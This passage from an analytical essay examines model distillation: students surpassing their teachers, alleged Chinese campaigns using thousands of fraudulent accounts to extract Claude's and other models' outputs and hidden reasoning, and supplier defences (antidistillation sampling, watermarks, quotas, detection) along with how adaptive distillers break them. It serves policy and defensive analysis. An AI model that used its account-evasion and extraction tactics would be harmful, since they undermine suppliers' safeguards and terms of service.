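Arguments about dependence on a supplier often assume that a student can at best equal its teacher. Huang and colleagues' experiment doesn't refute this, although it seemed to be the most dramatic refutation. Their subtitle includes "surpassing o1-preview", but the teacher was o1-mini, which beat the student by eight problems. *Scaling of Search and Learning* makes the same correction.

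Better evidence has appeared since. Much of it uses on-policy distillation, which corrects the student's own attempts token by token using the teacher's probabilities. *Dr. OPD* (2026) reports that a Qwen student with 1.7 billion weights remained well short of its 4-billion-weight teacher after ordinary on-policy distillation. When the researchers also told the student which attempts had reached the right answer, and used this to decide which of the teacher's corrections to follow most closely, the student passed the teacher's average score in maths. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), a student with 8 billion weights averaged 76.1 percent over six tasks, against 73.8 for its teacher and about 66 for a student trained by the ordinary method.

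The second teacher has less of an advantage than its 30 billion weights suggest. It uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so the student does more computation per token than the teacher does. Both teams also worked with open models, whose probabilities anyone can read. Still, the result in *Dr. OPD* has an explanation that would also apply to commercial teachers. The student had information about whether an answer was right, which the teacher's outputs lacked. A customer who can check answers can therefore train a student that surpasses the teacher in mathematics and programming, but has much less hope of doing so in work that nobody can check easily.

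Checking also helps a customer get more usable training data from the teacher. In *PROOF-Gen* (2026), the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, failed 473 of 834 attempts at a set of tasks for tool-using agents. Ordinary distillation would leave the failed tasks out of the training data, so the student would never see the hardest ones done properly. The researchers instead wrote an automatic loop that analyzes each failure and improves the hints for that task until the teacher succeeds, and the successful record then goes into the training data.

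Even a weaker teacher can improve a stronger student. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a small model that specialised in maths to train a stronger one. Although the training covered only maths, the student's score on difficult science questions rose from 38.9 to 56.5 percent, above the specialist's 51.8 percent. Busbridge and colleagues also saw some students predict text better than their teachers. Their formula can't reproduce this because it always gives the student a larger error than the teacher.

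So a student model can outperform its teacher. But the margins are modest, most of the tests have checkable answers, and nobody has shown that these methods can produce a student that outperforms a frontier model across the full range of tasks.

### Skill drawn out and skill passed on

A student that outperforms its teacher must have got some of its skill from elsewhere, probably from its own pre-training. Distillation in such cases draws out an ability the base model already had in some form, while in others it gives the student a new one. Test scores look the same either way, but the difference matters a lot to a supplier. If the skill was already there, the recipient could probably have reached it with another teacher or with reinforcement learning, and restricting outputs would only have delayed it.

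Muennighoff and colleagues favour the first explanation of their result. They think the base model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in its pre-training data, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated an ability it already had. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports this view. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on the shortest correct answers among its own samples beat two distilled models of the same size on every test but one. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a further case, in which reinforcement learning took a 7-billion-weight Qwen maths model to 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the standard version of that model. The Qwen model was released before the first reasoning model came out, so it couldn't have learned the reasoning style from such models' outputs on the web.

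The clearest evidence that skills and facts can also be new to the student comes from *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026). The researchers worked with artificial tables of four-digit numbers and made-up operations on them, which leaves little room for the student to have known the answers already. One teacher knew extra table entries. Another knew how to work through branching calculations, where a student used to simple chains would wrongly go from left to right. The results depended on the training rule:

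- Under a rule that penalises the student for writing what the teacher thinks unlikely, it learned the branching method from the second teacher. From the first it learned no new entries. It laid out every step correctly and filled in wrong numbers, such as 0135 for 8135.
- Under a rule that penalises the student for neglecting what the teacher thinks likely, it learned the new entries. It still couldn't do branching calculations, because the teacher that supplied the entries couldn't do them either.

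Both kinds of transfer are therefore possible, and a recipient can choose its approach according to what it wants. A model seems to learn facts only when the outputs cover them directly, as Gudibande and colleagues found with their 6,000 question-and-answer pairs, but it can learn a way of working from fewer examples and apply it to new problems.

DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion weights fits either explanation. Reinforcement learning alone might eventually have brought out the missing skill, but more than 10,000 steps had not done so, and the company says the approach takes enormous computing power. On DeepSeek's own smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion weights, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. For a recipient with few chips, it may make no practical difference whether its model lacked a skill or just needed too much computing power to bring it out.

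The distinction is also getting harder to draw, because pre-training data for base models now includes other models' outputs. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that it did not deliberately add AI-written text to its base model's training data, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Some of what later training "draws out" of a base model may therefore have come from another developer's frontier model. An international laboratory would face the same problem. If its members' citizens posted its answers online, other developers would collect them without opening an account.

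### Possession, development and the missing experiment

The experiments show that independent possession is possible. A customer with a decent open base model can use a few thousand well-chosen outputs to train a model that has much of the teacher's skill at a particular kind of task, and the supplier can't switch that model off. With Muennighoff and colleagues' method, the final training run took the equivalent of about seven hours on one chip. It is much less certain how much of a frontier model's full range a customer could acquire. The students in these studies had at most 72 billion weights. They did best on short problems with checkable answers and worst on long tasks in unfamiliar settings, where a frontier agent is most valuable.

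The experiments provide almost no direct evidence about development capability. They end with a test of the student model, and solving contest problems does not show an ability to design a training run. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues argue that easy distillation can hold a research group back, because its members learn to write clever prompts instead of learning how to build such models from first principles. If they are right, a country could acquire a good model and become slower at developing the next one. However, this is an opinion about research culture that they did not test.

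Experimenters could take two teams with the same base model, chips, budget and experience, and give one of them a frontier API for six months to use as it likes for distillation, grading and research help. They would then close the account and have each team design and pre-train a new model from scratch. They would compare the quality of these new models, and of another model from each team a year later. Adding a team that could use the API for research but not for training data would show which use mattered. CNAS's proposed comparison, training one model with distilled data and again without it, would measure only what the data add to that model.

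The teams could repeat the experiment at several budgets smaller than a frontier laboratory's to see whether the advantage grows or shrinks as spending rises, though they would still have to extrapolate to frontier scale. If the first team's lead had disappeared by the third model, an international laboratory could treat distillation as a loss of particular skills, serious for some and tolerable for the rest. If the lead had grown, closing a member's account would come too late to keep that member from becoming a developer.

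## What large-scale distillation of American models has achieved

Nobody has run that experiment, but American companies and officials say several Chinese developers have been training models on American outputs for about two years. These developers have their own base models, experienced researchers and too few advanced chips, so they should gain more from distillation than almost anyone else, including most members of an international laboratory.

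### What the American companies reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies used intermediaries that hid their identities. That month, OpenAI also told a House committee in a memo that DeepSeek had collected outputs from OpenAI's models, and Google reported attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning.

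Anthropic described a larger campaign in a letter to two senators in June. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, operators linked to Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe replies |
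| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of February's total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1 percent. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training, so Anthropic could watch MiniMax switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

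*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, warns that these counts are the supplier's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and in some cases heard from industry partners who had seen the same actors. The traffic was therefore probably real, but how the companies used the answers is much less certain, because a supplier can see the requests but not the training runs.

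### The joint advisory and its dates

The US government went further in September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation "the critical core" of their AI development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Like CNAS's similar inference, this is weak on its own, because cheap answers can be worth collecting even for a modest improvement. The agencies may have better evidence that they cannot publish.

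Some of what they did publish has the dates wrong, or at least confusingly compressed. The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out after that. The table below matches the list against release dates from an Epoch AI dataset. It leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI model.

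| DeepSeek release | Listed teachers that had come out since the previous row |
|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| V3 update (24 March 2025) | Claude 3.7 |
| R1 update (28 May 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 (21 August 2025) | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 (1 December 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The list makes more sense if "R1 and V3" includes the later updates that DeepSeek released under similar names. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before the R1 update, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, well after the period the advisory gives.

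The original R1 matters most because it convinced many people that China had nearly caught up. Of the teachers in the table, DeepSeek could have trained it only on the outputs of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Neither was a reasoning model, and GPT-4o was far behind R1 at contest maths. DeepSeek could have used them to write questions or clean data, but it could hardly have got R1's mathematical skill by imitating them. OpenAI's o1 would have been a far better teacher. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek extracted o1's hidden reasoning, but o1 is not among the twelve models on the list.

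The claim about Moonshot has a similar problem. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. The advisory repeats this and says that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5. But Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had about six weeks at most. Fable was also restricted for part of that time, starting on 12 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* concludes that Fable probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. That may be slightly too strong, because a developer can add data late, and Muennighoff and colleagues' final training run took under half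 an hour. But Fable can't be the source of most of K3's capabilities.

The advisory tells us more about what the companies wanted. It alleges that MiniMax, besides training on Claude's answers, used Anthropic's coding agent for its own software development, including writing, analysing and improving code. That would be a case of a developer using a rival's service to do research work. The agencies say that distillation makes development faster and cheaper, but not by how much.

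In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report. Its third finding is that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms are helping supply the training data. The committees had received classified briefings and consulted frontier developers, but they also drew on the September advisory, so their report is only partly independent of it. The three companies that supplied documents and briefings were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Those companies could explain why American businesses adopt Chinese models, but would know little about how Chinese developers train them.

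### What Chinese documents show

There is less evidence from the Chinese side. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the training material.

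Some of this distillation is done openly. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers published a paper on using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They then refined and scored the material and used it to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using plans written by GPT-4o to train a small model to coordinate teams of programming agents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.

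These documents support the claim that customers can keep selected skills. They are weaker evidence about the frontier, because they mostly describe smaller models learning particular jobs, often from teacher models that were no longer the best available. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but Reuters found none instructing companies to distill American models.

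### Who says distillation closed the gap

US Commerce Department officials raised the issue of distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. An American official familiar with those talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both views could be right, because distillation could be the largest of several causes.

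China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusation and defends the practice. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from the Georgetown centre that Toner heads, notes that the ministry's July statement flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that in September the ministry called distillation a common and essentially neutral technique, accused Washington of a double standard, and promised countermeasures against any sanctions.

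The ministry has a point about the double standard. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites Thinking Machines, an American developer that used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the post-training of its Inkling model. However, Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, and Thinking Machines could learn from it legally. The American complaint is mainly about false accounts and broken terms of service.

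Everyone here has something to gain.

- **The Commerce Department** administers the controls on chip exports. If Chinese companies caught up by distilling, the controls look less like a failure.
- **Anthropic** makes that argument explicitly. It says that people who can't see the distillation wrongly take China's progress as proof that export controls don't work. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how defensible its lead is. Blaming distillation makes rivals look dependent, but it also tells investors that customers can walk off with some of the product.
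- **Chinese developers** want credit for their own engineering, and their government wants to avoid sanctions.
- **Lambert**, a prominent sceptic, helped build the American open model Olmo 3, and he relies on synthetic data himself.

American officials also draw conflicting conclusions from China's distillation of American models. The House committees say Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distill.

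### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap vary with the test. Some compare Chinese models with American ones, and others compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured computer-security skills, and Clark (2026) quotes its results in *Import AI 465*. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks, and Barry covers a newer model from Z.AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

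| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, broad index, since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, broad index, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
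| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| AISI, quoted by Clark | Open models, computer security, 2026 | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 for most of 2025) |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, computer security | 6 to 7 months |

DeepSeek's V4 compares better with American models on public benchmarks than on private ones. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some with unpublished questions, and concluded that V4 was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On one maths contest, V4 scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Distillation aimed at popular benchmarks could produce this pattern, but so could any other training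 aimed at them.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap further, at least by some measures. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in tests by the evaluator Arena, K3 beat Fable 5 at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website or app that users see. But Arena ranks models by people's votes, and Gudibande and colleagues' raters readily mistook a good imitation of ChatGPT's style for knowledge.

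The timing does not fit well with distillation being the main reason the American lead narrowed. SCSP estimated the gap from a chart of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which 8 points is roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. By a later comparison, K3 was 5 points behind Fable 5. Most of the narrowing happened before the campaigns by Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, which began in mid-2025 or later according to the advisory, and the lead grew as those campaigns got under way.

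This doesn't rule out a large effect. DeepSeek may have distilled earlier and on a larger scale than anyone has documented. American developers also sped up, so without distillation Chinese models might have fallen much further behind. SCSP itself cautions that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese developers with genuine engineering gains.

### How much of the catching up distillation explains

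The most careful independent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), is tentative: distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.AI) combined, so distillation probably could not make up for the difference.

Evidence of what large-scale distillation has achieved is thin, as the essay admits. Distilling R1 into small Qwen models reduced the pre-training compute needed by several times on a science test and by orders of magnitude on a maths test, which mainly shows that the measured reduction depends heavily on the test. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the essay treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound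 on distillation's contribution.

A rough calculation shows what such savings could mean. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing brings about the same improvement in a model, so that the gap should be measured on a logarithmic scale. A saving of a factor $k$ then closes a share

$$s = \frac{\log k}{\log 10}$$

of a tenfold gap. A threefold saving closes about 48 percent of it and a sixfold saving about 78 percent. If Epoch AI is roughly right, distillation could be the largest single reason that Chinese developers keep up, and still leave them well short of the frontier.

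These figures probably overstate the effect on the gap. American developers also distill from their own larger models, including some they never release, so only the extra help that Chinese companies get from other developers' models narrows the gap. The saving also varies by stage of training. Lambert points out in a February article for Interconnects that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to generating the student's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace.

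Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning grows. He thinks it is most useful when a developer enters a field where it has little experience, such as research-level physics. The developer can then train on a frontier model's solutions before starting reinforcement learning. Much work remains after that, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that frontier outputs are an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but doesn't think losing them would massively hamper Chinese developers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing them would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies and milder for large technology firms with their own data.

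This evidence still best fits Toner's view that distillation clearly helps but is probably not the main reason China is close to the United States in AI. Calling distillation "the core" of Chinese strategy goes beyond anything the agencies have published. It would be just as hard to defend calling it "negligible", since companies would be unlikely to keep replacing banned accounts if it made no difference.

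Distillation helped Chinese companies that could already train large models. It did not create new developers, and none of this measures what a recipient could do if it started with less. Distillation also contributed to independent possession on a wide scale, because several of these companies publish their weights. Anyone with suitable computers can now run models trained partly on outputs from Claude or GPT, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can switch them off.

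### Why counting exchanges does not measure capability

An exchange can be as short as a score out of ten or as long as the record of an agent repairing a program, and nobody outside Anthropic and the companies knows the average length. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and calculated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. If the average was 1,000 tokens, they collected about 16 billion, slightly less than Olmo 3 used for the corresponding stage.

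The counts also include material that never reached a student model. MiniMax's own software work with Claude Code would have produced exchanges, and Anthropic says one network of intermediaries mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Developers also discard much of their material, as Muennighoff and colleagues did in keeping 1,000 of 59,000 examples. But Anthropic could count only exchanges with its own models, and only from the accounts it found.

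Ranking companies by their number of exchanges can be misleading. DeepSeek made 150,000, and MiniMax made more than 80 times as many. Lambert considered DeepSeek's total negligible for a model the size of V4, though it is 150 times the number of examples that Muennighoff and colleagues used to improve a smaller model's contest maths. Two months later, V4 was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had ever tested.

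Evidence about particular skills would reveal more, because a model that learned mainly from Claude should be weak where Claude refuses to answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* makes this argument about K3, using UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, K3 scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent with their safeguards switched off. The American models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests of this kind, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples.

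It is a clever argument but not a conclusive one. Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking than into coding, or K3 may be weaker than its rivals at any long and difficult task. A fairer test would include a second developer with similar resources that had not trained on American outputs. If $L$ is how many months a developer trails the frontier in a skill, the test would compare

$$D = (L_{\text{blocked}} - L_{\text{open}})_{\text{suspect}} - (L_{\text{blocked}} - L_{\text{open}})_{\text{control}}$$

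where "blocked" means skills for which the teacher refuses to answer and "open" means the rest. Suppose the suspected distiller trails by four months in open skills and nine in blocked ones, and the other developer by six and eight. Then $D$ is three months, which is a rough measure of how much the missing outputs mattered. The difficulty is finding a developer for the comparison, since American models' answers are all over the web.

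One result already points the other way. According to the House report, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Few outsiders could have collected Mythos's answers. Zhipu may have trained the skill itself, in which case withholding Mythos's outputs did little to stop it. Or the skill may have come from ordinary programming examples, since the agencies say Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by midyear.

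## Which access restrictions reduce the leak, and what they cost

A supplier can leave information out of its answers, alter the answers so that others can learn less from them, control who receives them, or restrict by contract what customers do with them. Each restriction also reduces the benefit to honest users, so the supplier needs to weigh that loss against how much of the leak the restriction prevents.

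*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of changing a model's answers to reduce the leak. A Qwen teacher model with 14 billion weights answered 10,000 prompts. Jiang trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen student on each altered set of answers to measure the leak, then tested the teacher with the same alteration switched on to see what a customer would lose.

| What the student trained on | Student, maths | Student, programming | Service's own maths score |
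|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered answers | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heavily paraphrased answers | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| Answers of which 30% were deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Answers without the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Wrong answers hurt customers far more than the student, lowering the service's maths score by 18 points and the student's by about one. Paraphrasing didn't lower the student's maths score, but it introduced errors into the service's code. Removing the reasoning was the only measure that had a large effect on the student, and it did so only in maths.

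### Withholding token probabilities

A supplier that returns only text prevents customers from training a student on the teacher's full list of probabilities. It also blocks ordinary on-policy distillation and the attack with which Carlini and colleagues recovered a model's last layer. Suppliers used to offer these probabilities widely, but many have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

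Withholding output probabilities would affect few people. Some developers use them to judge how far to trust a model's output when it sorts documents or flags fraud, but people who ask for a translation never look at them.

Withholding a model's probabilities blocks the most exact way of copying it, but not the most productive one, which is training on the text it generates. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) cites a proof that an efficient algorithm can learn certain language models from their probabilities. It also concludes from earlier experiments that training on generated text transfers capability better than training on probabilities does. DeepSeek's small student models, for example, learned from text alone.

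### Hiding or summarising the reasoning

After training on answers without the working, Jiang's student model skipped the working itself and became worse at maths. Its programming score did not fall, probably because a finished program already contains the solution step by step. Hiding a model's reasoning therefore protects mathematical skill much better than programming skill, and programming matters more for AI research.

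The drop in accuracy for customers in this experiment, from 78.4 to 12.6 percent, looks too large. Jiang's method removes the reasoning after the model has written its response, so the final answer should be as correct as before. The drop suggests that many answers were lost or damaged, and the student model may have trained on the same damaged material. Commercial reasoning models avoid this problem by hiding their reasoning and then giving a complete answer. Their customers can't check the reasoning, which is a serious loss for an engineer who has to sign off a calculation but a trivial one for someone planning a holiday.

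Most suppliers now show customers summaries of their models' reasoning. Libon and colleagues report that Anthropic, like OpenAI, does this, and that leaked source code showed Anthropic's coding agent summarising the model's reasoning between actions. Summaries are more useful to customers than hiding the reasoning entirely, but they protect much less, since Allouah and colleagues' small student model learned school maths far better from summaries than from answers alone. Summarising may give more protection for agents, because Lù and Reddy's student model for web tasks learned little from recorded actions alone.

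### Altering the reasoning so that it teaches less

Some researchers try to keep the reasoning visible and spoil it as training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, did this by changing how the teacher picks each token. The supplier keeps a small model of its own, the proxy, to stand in for the unknown student. It also keeps a second copy of the proxy, with its weights shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as maths. The teacher then draws its next token from

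$$\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_T + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}\right), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \frac{\log p_{\text{worse}} - \log p_{\text{proxy}}}{\epsilon}$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's probability for a token, $\tau$ is the temperature, $\epsilon$ is the size of the shift, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A token gets a bonus if the worsened copy likes it more than the original proxy does. Training on such tokens pushes a student's weights partly in the same harmful direction.

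If "so" and "hence" are equally likely next words and "hence" gets a bonus of 1, its odds rise by a factor of $e \approx 2.7$ and its probability rises from 50 to 73 percent. The same bonus would raise a word with a probability of 0.1 percent to only about 0.3 percent. The bonus therefore mostly affects choices where the teacher had little preference, and the text stays fairly plausible.

In tests on maths problems, the teacher could still score 70 percent while producing reasoning that left the student worse off than if it had never trained on it. Simply raising the temperature did the same damage only when the teacher's own score dropped to 20 percent. The defence is clearly better than crude noise, but it still makes the teacher much less accurate. In the range where the teacher stays useful, Libon and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at about 40 percent for the student and 20 percent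 for the teacher. A hospital using the teacher would not accept a fifth fewer correct answers to slow down the developer's competitor.

The altered reasoning can also look strange. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found ungrammatical passages, nonsense tokens and loops of repeated words in it, all of which erode users' trust. The paper's own method concentrates its changes on the sentences that most influence the final answer and keeps the rest coherent. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) observes that models' reasoning includes many self-directed remarks that carry little content but are hard for a student model to predict. Its method rewrites the reasoning to disrupt training, and human judges and similarity measures indicated that the information survived. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also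 tries to keep the reasoning fluent while making it less useful for training a student model.

The evidence for all these methods comes mostly from distillers who do not try to adapt. Libon and colleagues show that modest changes in what the distiller can do are enough to reverse the conclusion about whether antidistillation sampling works, and they warn that a defence whose protection is overstated may be worse than none. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that defences also fail easily once reinforcement learning is used. The supplier must also guess in advance which skill the distiller wants and what the student model is like, while a customer who saves the answers has years to find a better way to use them.

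### Linking the randomness across accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make answers collected from many accounts less useful for distillation without degrading any individual answer. A model uses random numbers to choose its tokens. Under this scheme, the supplier derives those numbers from the topic of the request and how many times the account has asked about that topic. One account asking repeatedly still gets independent answers, with exactly the model's usual probabilities. But when two accounts each make their fifth request on the same topic, the model uses the same random numbers for both.

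A distiller who spreads similar requests over many accounts therefore collects many near-duplicates. With $K$ accounts making $T$ requests each, the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. In the simplest version of the scheme, where every request is the same, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. With 50 accounts and 1,000 requests each, the distiller would have 50,000 answers that are about as useful for training as 1,000, and the bound on the gap would be about seven times wider.

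Student models distilled under the scheme from a Qwen model with 397 billion weights did worse at maths and programming. This is encouraging because most other defences make the supplier choose between serving its customers well and protecting its secrets. However, the scheme is "lossless" only for each customer separately. If thirty pupils each make their first request with the same essay prompt, they could all get the same essay. The scheme also does nothing about requests that really differ, so a distiller that asks varied questions would keep much of what it collected.

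### Watermarks that a student inherits

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half at every step, and the model slightly favours tokens from one half. Anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens in a text and check whether there are more than chance would produce. Diao and colleagues describe earlier work showing that such watermarks are "radioactive", meaning that a student model trained on marked text picks up a trace of the pattern, even when only a small part of its training data was marked.

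The trace can be very faint and still show up in a large sample. If a student picks favoured tokens 51 percent of the time when chance would give 50, then over 100,000 tokens the excess is

$$\frac{0.51 - 0.50}{0.5/\sqrt{100{,}000}} \approx 6.3$$

standard deviations, which is far too much to blame on luck.

Watermarks affect users little, although most schemes shift the model's choice of words slightly. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) adds them by having a second model rewrite the reasoning, and uses the same technique to make the reasoning less useful for training another model, the student. A watermark can reveal copying only after the student exists, and only if the supplier can obtain enough of the student's text, so it doesn't prevent copying. A grade of 0 or 1 is too short to hold a watermark, so this method can't detect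 a customer who uses the service to grade a model that way. A positive result also doesn't prove deliberate copying, because a developer could pick up a watermark innocently from ordinary web pages. DeepSeek says its base model absorbed OpenAI's answers this way.

### Identity checks and quotas

Identity checks are meant to keep out customers the supplier won't serve. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which distillers had exploited most. The checks burden people who can't easily prove who they are and those who would rather not tell a foreign company.

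The checks work poorly while middlemen resell access. CNAS describes a mature Chinese market of "transfer stations", one of which lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary business expenses. The most successful reseller of Claude access had completed over 50,000 transactions. American cloud companies also sell access to these models, and Amazon's AWS promises not to share customers' prompts or answers with the models' developers. That promise protects honest businesses, but it also prevents the developers from seeing who is asking for what.

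Quotas are weak against mass collection spread over many accounts, as the alleged Alibaba campaign shows. Its 28.8 million exchanges, spread over almost 25,000 accounts and 45 days, come to about 26 per account per day. An office worker could easily make that many requests, and a programmer using an agent makes far more, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would have made the service useless for software development. Quotas become useful when each verified person can hold only one account, since a distiller would then need almost 25,000 people to cooperate.

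### Detection and shared warnings

Suppliers can also look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a harmless request for expert data analysis, which becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods exposed DeepSeek's accounts.

The September 2026 advisory is mainly about this kind of defence. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three actions to American AI companies:

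1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and act on them. Warning signs include subscriptions that deliver far more use than their price suggests, new accounts that go straight to their limits, and traffic on the scale of a large company.
2. Subtly alter the responses to suspected distillers, so that the campaign pays off less.
3. Share intelligence among model developers, cloud platforms and API resellers, to reveal campaigns spread across several of them.

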